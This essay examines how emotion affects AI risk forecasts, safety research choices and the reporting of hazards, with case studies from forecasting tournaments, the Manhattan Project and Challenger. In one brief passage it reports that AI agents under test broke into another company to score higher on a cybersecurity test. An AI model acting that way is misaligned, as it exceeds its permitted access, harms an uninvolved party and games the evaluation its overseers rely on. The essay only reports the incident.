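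This failure of the calmer group is little evidence about who is right about extinction. A person can expect rapid progress because they are excited, because they are afraid, or because they have looked at the trend. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, where the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. People who work on a technology may expect too much of it because they hope it will succeed, or just because they think technology in general moves fast. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

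The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk. This is slight evidence against general pessimism as the explanation for high estimates. People who overrated every danger should have been less accurate on questions about nuclear and biological weapons, where mostly nothing happened. The test is weak, though, because many of the questions were about technology, where pessimism was unlikely to make forecasts less accurate.

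More recent forecasts show the same order. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions covering 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

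It would have been a mistake to ignore company leaders' forecasts on this occasion, even though they have an obvious interest in saying that their products will soon be powerful. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but openly reports some forecasts that were badly wrong, including one that gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

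### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament's mixed teams had many subjects to cover, and perhaps the two sides never properly understood each other on AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about it. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts recommended by staff of the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. The participants read, wrote and talked over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31.

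| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 shrank from 5.8 to 5.3 in log-odds, and many participants said the arguments weren't what had moved them. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of it can't explain much of the remaining gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that it will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100.

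The 1,000-year forecast is the most useful for judging whether gloom explains the gap. It covered a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. If the concerned group were simply gloomier by a constant 5.3 in log-odds, their forecast would have been 99%, compared with the sceptics' 30%. Their actual forecast was 40%. So the two groups had similar fears about AI's long-term effects and disagreed mostly about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. The sceptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high.

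Fear could still have affected the nearer forecast, because a catastrophe by 2100 could kill a participant's children, while it is hard to feel anything about one in 2700. But fear's effect would have to be several times as large as it is in laboratory studies to explain a gap of this size.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributed much of the disagreement to differences in worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that large mammals on most continents often died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous first.

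A reader who commented on these results asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only this one about AI. Finding out would be a good test for motivated reasoning. If the group would as readily believe a six-step argument about the economy or the climate, then trusting long arguments is a general habit, which might be right or wrong. But if they believe such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The collaboration didn't test this.

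Another commenter thought the concerned group had more to lose by changing their minds. If the concerned group are right about AI risk, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster who raises their risk estimate from 0.1% to 2% gives up almost nothing. This is plausible, but superforecasters have a reputation for good judgment to protect, and admitting to a twentyfold error might hurt.

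There was also some sign of social influence. Both groups thought that a change of mind among their peers was one of the events that would change their own minds most. That may be sensible, because peers have information, but it would also let a mistake last for as long as everyone waits for everyone else.

### What researchers worry about and what they expect

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 of the completed surveys. About 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse, while only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment or control.

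In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers complained the survey was biased towards alarm, partly because AI Impacts had received money from funders who worry about extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about outcomes like extinction in four different wordings. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth, so the choice among those wordings made little difference.

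At face value, these surveys are hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake news. If researchers worried in proportion to expected deaths, extinction should have been by far the most common answer in London's survey. The 5% may just be a small number researchers give when asked for one, rather than a belief they think about or act on. Or they may mean it but feel little, as people do about floods they can't picture. They may also have taken "worries" to mean problems they already see at work. In any case, a researcher's top worry doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is, so it would go too far to conclude from O'Donovan and colleagues' 3% that the rest think extinction is out of the question.

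Self-selection probably matters less here than in smaller surveys with a clear theme. The response rate was only 7.6%, but the invitation went to a random sample of nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers, and the questions covered many topics. Even if the people most worried about extinction had been half as likely as others to reply, their true share would be under 7%.

The researchers were optimistic overall, with 87% saying that AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. This difference could come from self-interest, from what they see at work, or from companies hiring optimists.

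One result seems to go against the simplest version of the affect heuristic, in which people judge AI by a single good or bad feeling and so worry less if they want it faster. About half the researchers thought AGI inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But O'Donovan and colleagues compared groups, so the 5% who named these worries may not have been the people who wanted speed. Believing that AGI is coming could easily make most researchers enthusiastic and a few afraid.

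### A panel of risk specialists

Specialists in AI risk give much more alarming figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 of them, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and revise their answers. The panel assessed 24 risks over the next five years, assuming that nobody took new precautions. On average, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

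In these estimates, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. They are therefore not estimates of extinction. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an expert who gave AI-driven unemployment a 15% chance of doing that much economic harm was not necessarily alarmed.

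The form of the question may also have raised the figures. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what would happen might divide it evenly, putting 20% on the worst level, which is close to the panel's highest average. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85). The panel's answers don't imply quite that figure because the categories overlap, but few members may have noticed the combined risk their answers implied.

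Selection must also affect the estimates, since people who think AI is harmless don't usually become specialists in its risks or volunteer for three rounds of questions about them. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies. Because their study used a different panel and threshold from other surveys and didn't measure emotion, we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from fear.

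### Forecasters who changed their minds

A survey records opinions at one moment, while a forecaster's regular updates show what changes their mind. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has published such updates to its forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities. Its members are openly alarmed about AI, so a reader might suspect them of treating every development as a sign that catastrophe is near.

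The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster AI progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace by their numerical measures, and they later raised this to about 75%. One of the scenario's writers had already moved his own forecasts to later dates.

Forecast dates became earlier again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. They gave specific reasons, including new measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only a slight change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

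The change in November was much larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. At that time, Kokotajlo had thought there was a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

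In 2025, progress was slower than the forecasters expected, and in 2026 it was faster. If fear had steadily inflated their forecasts, progress should have been slower than expected in both years. They also said in advance how unlikely they thought the new evidence was, which makes a large change of mind easier to justify.

Emotion could still have affected how much weight they gave that evidence. METR thought the true pace might be 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the 80% was a guess. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. A calmer group might have waited for a second measurement. Their dates are easy to check, since anyone will be able to see by the end of 2027 whether companies still need human AI researchers.

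## How emotional stance affects the choice of research

Two researchers who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may spend the next five years on different problems. Their feelings could contribute to this difference by affecting which dangers they pay attention to, how far they look beyond familiar methods, and whether they think any effort is worthwhile. Most of the evidence comes from people outside AI, including the physicists who built the first atomic bombs.

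### Which dangers get attention

In 2014 the political scientists Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson made some Americans anxious about immigration, then let them browse a mock news site with threatening and unthreatening stories about immigration and stories on other subjects. The anxious people tended to read, remember and agree with the threatening stories. If alarm about AI works the same way, an alarmed researcher will know the worrying experiments better than the reassuring ones and will probably choose projects that follow up the worrying ones. This may be a good use of their time, because somebody has to investigate worrying results, but it is a poor way to find out how common those results are.

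People who fear the same outcome can still disagree about what to work on. During the Second World War, the physicist I. I. Rabi turned down an offer to become associate director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He was worried about the same enemy as the physicists who joined the laboratory, but he was working on radar and thought the Allies could lose the war without enough of it.

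A frightening incident can also change what companies work on. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it forced the company to pause training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down: the same incident, and the much faster progress of AI since about the summer. Altman's gut reaction may not have caused OpenAI's pause, though. He attributed the pause to the breach, which was also new evidence about what agents might do, so an executive who felt nothing might have paused too.

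### Threat and familiar methods

Fear might make people stick to what they know. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that this happens to individuals, groups and organisations. They defined a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. According to their threat-rigidity thesis, people under threat take in less information from fewer sources, and a few people near the top take over the decisions. Both changes push people towards the response they have practised most. Staw and colleagues based the thesis on earlier research, including laboratory experiments on stress, and collected no new data.

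Abraham Luchins demonstrated this kind of rigidity in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. To get 100 units from jars that hold 21, 127 and 3, one fills the 127-unit jar, then pours from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several puzzles like this, Luchins asked for 20 units from jars that hold 23, 49 and 3. The practised method works, but 23 − 3 is simpler. Many people missed the short cut, and schoolchildren missed it even more often when he turned the task into a speed test.

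Habitual responses often work well in a familiar emergency, but the literature review *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* concludes that they tend to fail when a threat is large, new and unforeseen. Many people would describe advanced AI that way. A frightened safety team might run more of the tests it already knows just as models start to fail in new ways.

But a short deadline can justify staying with a familiar method even if the researcher feels no fear. Suppose a familiar way of testing models yields one useful result a month, while a new method would take a year to develop and then yield three a month. Both would have yielded 18 results after 18 months, and only after that would the new method have yielded more. A researcher who expects dangerous AI within a year should stay with the familiar method, and one who expects it in ten years should develop the new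 one, regardless of how they feel.

Other research suggests that feeling bad makes people more careful. In 1990 Herbert Bless and colleagues put students in a good or a bad mood and had them listen to arguments for raising student fees. Sad students found only the strong arguments persuasive, while happy students hardly distinguished between strong and weak ones. The usual explanation is that people take a bad mood as a sign that something is wrong and needs attention.

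Threats can also make people bolder. In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. George and colleagues (2006) combined this finding with threat rigidity to predict how organisations respond when their legitimacy is in danger. Both effects could occur if people gamble when they fear losing resources but become rigid when they fear losing control.

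Later research partly supports both sides. In 2008 Matthijs Baas and colleagues combined 102 results on mood and creativity. On average, people in a bad mood were about as creative as people in a neutral one. But fear and anxiety were associated with less creativity, especially less flexible thinking, while sadness made no difference. Happiness was associated with somewhat more creativity. Feeling relaxed didn't help as happiness did, so a calm researcher wouldn't necessarily be inventive. The two literatures may not conflict, because the careful students were sad and the inflexible people were afraid.

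Clark Gilbert found a similar split in a 2005 study of newspapers facing the internet. Publishers who saw it as a threat spent more on it but kept their old routines, and so put much the same newspaper online. By analogy, alarm about AI could bring a lot of money into safety research without making the research more original.

Amabile and Conti (1999) followed a large technology company through heavy job cuts and found that creativity fell during the cuts and partly recovered afterwards. Job cuts also bring chaos and extra work, so fear may not have been the cause. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of research on the theory that threat makes people rigid, and found that many studies had strayed from its assumptions and core arguments. Among other things, they say researchers still need to clarify what kind of threat has this effect.

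### Despair and "Death with Dignity"

Whether effort is worthwhile depends on how much it can lower the risk, not on how high the risk is. A researcher who thinks good work could lower the risk from 90% to 89% has as much reason to do it as one who thinks it could lower the risk from 10% to 9%. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% but believes nothing will lower it has no such reason.

In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 248 samples from research on health campaigns and found that frightening messages tended to change attitudes and behaviour. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger.

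Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for people who had lost that belief. On 1 April 2022 he posted a LessWrong essay announcing a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should help it die with a little more dignity. He measured dignity in log-odds of survival, the scale used earlier for the size of a bias, and counted each doubling of the odds as one unit. A doubling raises a 0.1% chance of survival to just under 0.2%, and a 50% chance to 67%. Both count equally, so people can take pride in good work that almost certainly won't save anyone.

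Yudkowsky's main practical argument was against plans that assume convenient facts. Some people reason that if alignment is very hard, everyone will die whatever they do, so they may as well act as if it is easy. He replied that such people have stepped out of reality into a more comfortable world. He expected them to make another convenient assumption at the next obstacle, and the chance that all the assumptions are true falls quickly. Three independent assumptions that are each 20% likely have only a 0.8% chance of all being true. He also thought that any lucky break would probably be one nobody had predicted, and that only people who had kept facing the real situation could use it.

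Researchers can plan for favourable cases without believing that those cases are likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy. One project would raise the chance of survival by five percentage points, but only if alignment is easy. Another would raise it by one point, but only if alignment is hard. The expected gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points from the first project and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points from the second. A researcher who has decided to assume that alignment is easy forgets to multiply by 0.1 and chooses the wrong project. If the first project would raise the chance of survival by ten points instead of five, its expected gain would be 1 point and it would be the better choice.

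Readers reacted to the essay in very different ways. One wrote that seeing it so strongly upvoted "makes me feel like I'm going crazy", and didn't expect the essay to make anyone happier or more productive. Others expected it to demoralise some people and harm them psychologically. But the essay, together with a technical report whose strategy seemed unworkable, "finally convinced" another reader "to try to solve alignment". This reader planned to spend four days thinking about the problem and expected it to remain a hobby. Another decided that the work couldn't be left to experts, and was rather happy to think of helping to save the world.

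In another comment, a reader said their brother had decided not to worry about AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cultish following. People like him rarely comment on LessWrong, and neither do people who read the essay, lost heart and stopped visiting.

Such testimony can't show whether the essay increased or reduced the amount of alignment research. If one reader took up the work full time and three others each did a third less, the total would stay the same, but the comments might mention only the first reader. The essay's date also left some readers unsure whether Yudkowsky meant it, so readers weren't all reacting to the same message.

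### Fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, is a better-documented case of fear affecting scientists' choices. In 1942, many people believed that German scientists were two years ahead. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reflecting on the Bomb*, the physicist Leona Woods Marshall recalls "a persistent and ever-present fear" that the Germans would build the bomb first. The chemist Glenn Seaborg called it a "most terrifying period" and thought that young people who condemned the bomb didn't understand how frightening it was because they hadn't lived through it.

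The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat didn't want to build a weapon. In a passage quoted by Miller (2005), he wrote that he "gradually" worked out a rationale and convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too. His fear was reasonable given what he knew, but the Germans had given up their project long before he found out.

By the end of 1944, Rotblat had learned that there was no German bomb, and he left Los Alamos, but hardly anyone else did. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, finds it remarkable that few people there questioned whether to continue, although Germany was nearly beaten and Japan was known to lack the resources for a bomb. If only fear of a German bomb had kept them there, many more should have left.

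Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that the most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the theory was right. Others felt a duty to end the war with Japan and save American lives. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

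Momentum is another explanation. When the BBC asked the physicist Richard Feynman how he felt about having taken part, he said that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Comparing two of the project's laboratories gives this some support. At Los Alamos, scientists were hurrying to assemble the bombs. In Chicago, where the main problems had largely been solved and the pace was slower, scientists began to discuss what nuclear weapons would do to the world. In June 1945 a group there sent the government the Franck Report, which advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place. But Chicago also had different people, including Leo Szilard and James Franck, who might have raised these questions at any pace.

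Byers describes how, after Germany lost, many scientists began to fear a postwar arms race instead. Scientists in Chicago used that fear to argue for international control and against using the bomb on a city. Others used a similar worry to justify finishing the bomb. In a November 1945 speech, now published as *Farewell, Los Alamos*, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory there, recalled colleagues who had argued that the world should know what was possible and deal with it while the horror of war was fresh.

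Oppenheimer listed fear of the enemy, curiosity, a sense of adventure and several political arguments as reasons for building the atomic bomb, and said he had probably used them all himself. He then said the real reason was an "organic necessity", because a scientist can't stop such a thing. He also warned that "what people say of their motives is not adequate". His warning applies to his own explanation too, since he gave it to people who had just built the bomb.

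Even Rotblat's departure shows how unreliable a stated reason can be. The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat keep his true reason secret, so the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A historian with only that record would have concluded that he left out of personal anxiety. Rotblat's own account also involves more than the end of his fear of a German bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked him, but he stayed for months afterwards. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he was unhappy about the work but couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a short cut.

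### Building AI before someone worse does

Some people who think AI is dangerous use an argument much like Rotblat's to justify building it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, opposed a pause partly for the same reason. He also argued that a careful company can set an example that others have to follow, which he calls a race to the top.

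A LessWrong commenter, replying to StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, put rough numbers on the argument against one company stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when that company builds advanced AI, and only 60% when anyone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

The comparison leaves out how the company's presence affects the race. Suppose it has two rivals and each of the three is equally likely to finish first. The chance of a good outcome is (80% + 60% + 60%) / 3 ≈ 67%. If that chance would have been 60% without the company, the company does good by taking part. But if the rivals would have gone more slowly without it, making the chance 70%, it does harm. If its example also makes the rivals more careful, so that a good outcome is 70% likely when one of them wins even in the faster race,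 the average rises to 73% and taking part is worthwhile again.

| Effect of the careful company on its rivals | Chance of a good outcome without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 67% |
| Makes them hurry | 70% | 67% |
| Makes them hurry, but also take more care | 70% | 73% |

Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. His critics mainly dispute the sizes of these effects, which no one has measured. The argument is also open to wishful thinking, because the founders of all three companies may believe that their own company is the careful one. Each would then have a reason to build, even if none of them trusted the others.

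Fear of rivals in AI can also last longer than the fear that brought people to Los Alamos. Rotblat could leave when Germany gave up its bomb project, but it may never be clear that every authoritarian government has stopped trying to build advanced AI. Amodei does name a different condition for stopping, which is that Anthropic comes to believe AI can't be built safely.

People who join an AI company to make it safer may also drift away from that aim. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, warned in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mainly on making AI more powerful. He advised them to consider that they might be fooling themselves. He gave no figures, and nobody seems to have tracked what such recruits later worked on.

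Safety researchers could end up working on capabilities without becoming less worried. Capabilities teams may have more jobs, or a safety technique may turn out to make a better product. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to align AI, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A busy researcher may also stop asking why they joined, as Feynman did.

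### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher safety standard. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January.

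Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted the stated reason for the delay. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another noticed that the delay would end at about the time a new Congress took office. A third reader thought a fake pause unlikely, because Anthropic had a lot of trust to lose and little to gain. All of them were guessing from outside the company, and the decision could have come from fear, calm prudence or commercial calculation.

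The delay may also matter less than it sounds. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thought this estimate was slightly low. He expected a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research, which he thought would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company continued it. After Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

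Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related work. This move got less attention than the delay, but it may matter more for the choice of research. The employees' research changed because the company reassigned them, whatever they felt about the danger. Some may have worried about AI for years while working on capabilities, and others may not be worried now.

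## How fear and confidence affect the reporting of hazards

A researcher who sees an AI model do something alarming may report it because they fear a hazard, such as the model hurting people, or keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking, such as losing their job or looking foolish. They can feel both fears at once, so we can't predict whether a laboratory's staff will make many reports or few just from knowing that they are frightened.

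### From noticing a problem to reporting it

A report comes at the end of several steps, and a feeling can stop a person at any of them.

| Step | What can stop a person |
|---|---|
| Noticing that something is odd | Overconfidence, because people seldom check a system that has always worked |
| Judging that it is dangerous | Overconfidence again, or a dread so strong that they look for a comforting explanation |
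| Expecting a report to help | Resignation |
| Accepting the personal cost | Fear of the consequences |

A person who weighs all this deliberately will report a problem if:

p × q × H > r × C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, q is the chance that a report would prevent the harm, and H is what the person would give up to prevent it. The chance of punishment is r, and C is what the person would lose if punished. Suppose a tester puts p at 10% and q at 20%, would give up $1 million to prevent the harm, and sees a 1% chance of losing a job and shares worth $1 million. Then pqH is $20,000 and rC is $10,000, so the tester reports the problem.

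The tester would stay silent if overconfidence lowered p to 4%, if resignation lowered q to 5%, or if fear of punishment raised r to 3%. A manager who received no report couldn't tell which of these had happened. Fear of the hazard usually makes a report more likely, by raising p or H.

People don't always weigh the risks before staying silent, though. *Silenced by Fear* (Kish-Gephart, Detert and colleagues, 2009) proposes that silence depends on how intense the fear is and how much time a person has to respond. An employee whose boss turns on them in a meeting may freeze before thinking. With milder fear, they may follow a rule they learned long ago, such as never correcting a boss in public. With more time, they can weigh the risks. Silence can also become a habit, so that speaking up no longer occurs to them. Such an employee may not feel afraid, so a survey about fear would miss them.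 The paper builds its theory from research in several fields and doesn't test it on new data.

### Why a low error count can mean silence

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected hospital units with better leaders and better teamwork to make fewer drug errors. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 staff filled in a questionnaire about their unit and its nurse manager.

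The results were the opposite of what she expected. Units that rated their manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

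According to Edmondson, a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. The detected rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. One unit could look ten times as safe as another despite being slightly more dangerous. For example, a unit that made 30 errors per thousand patient days but detected only 8% of them would record 2.4, while one that made 25 and detected 95% would record almost 24.

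Edmondson acknowledges that the study couldn't measure how many errors the units actually made. She found that coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, and at 0.31 with errors that also showed up in charts. This fits her explanation, but with only eight units the difference could easily be due to chance. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to leadership, which is some evidence that the open units didn't just have sicker patients.

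Those nurses differed in what is now called psychological safety, a shared belief that people can raise problems at work without being punished or humiliated. In 2017 Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 people, and found that people who felt psychologically safe shared more information and did more to learn from their work. In much of this research, the same people report both their feelings and their behaviour, so someone who likes their job may describe both too favourably.

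A 2021 meta-analysis by Elad Sherf and colleagues separated speaking up from staying silent. An employee can do a lot of both, by raising many small matters and hiding a large one. Psychological safety was more closely related to how much people held back, and a sense of having influence to how much they spoke up. Reducing r in the formula may therefore not be enough if staff still think q is close to zero.

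### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that gas sometimes reached the rings. Fear led one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to report the hazard in July 1985. He wrote to Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, of his "honest and very real fear" that NASA would lose a flight unless the company gave the joint top priority.

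On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol advised NASA in a telephone conference not to launch below 53°F (12°C). This was the joint's temperature on the coldest earlier launch, after which engineers found more soot behind a ring than they had ever seen. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, objected that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said that the advice appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against it.

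Thiokol's team asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, made their case again and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the four managers recommended launching. When NASA asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

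Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one. It flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two in that many missions would have been about 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and roughly one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

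The two estimates are 6.9 apart in log-odds, about ten times the shift that fear produces in laboratory studies, so the managers' mood is unlikely to be the main explanation. Feynman quoted a NASA document according to which the shuttle's chance of success was necessarily very close to 1 because it carried people. He couldn't tell whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The managers' figure may have started as a requirement that people later treated as a forecast.

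In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how damaged O-rings came to look normal to engineers. The design was meant to keep hot gas from ever reaching the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one. They studied the damage, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and accepted the risk. When later flights caused similar damage, they no longer treated it as a warning because they had seen it before. When worse damage appeared, they analysed that and accepted it too. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Each safe landing seemed to confirm the previous decision, as did safe landings after foam loss in the years before the Columbia accident.

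### How much of it was emotion

Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. She blamed procedure much more than the popular account does, which holds that managers knew the danger and gave in to pressure. One of the rules was that engineers had to support an objection with numbers. Boisjoly had photographs of soot and a strong sense that cold made things worse, but he couldn't say by how much. His fear contained useful information, but under NASA's rules it couldn't support an objection without numbers.

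The engineers also had better data than they used. They argued about temperature mainly from the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. When the commission later included the flights without damage, the data showed that rings were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four cold launches would be well under 1%, although this calculation ignores that the commission could choose the dividing line after seeing the data. A chart of all the flights might have helped the engineers more than extra courage would have.

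Emotion still seems to have affected who kept arguing. Hardy worked for NASA, an important customer whose business Thiokol wanted to keep. Boisjoly had already made his case twice, so he may have stayed silent at the end more because he had given up than because he was afraid. Other engineers in the room had said little all evening, and nobody can now tell whether they were afraid, unsure or content to leave the decision to managers. Fear would have been reasonable, since Thiokol took away much of Boisjoly's and McDonald's responsibility after they testified to the commission. McDonald got his back only after members of Congress intervened.

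### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

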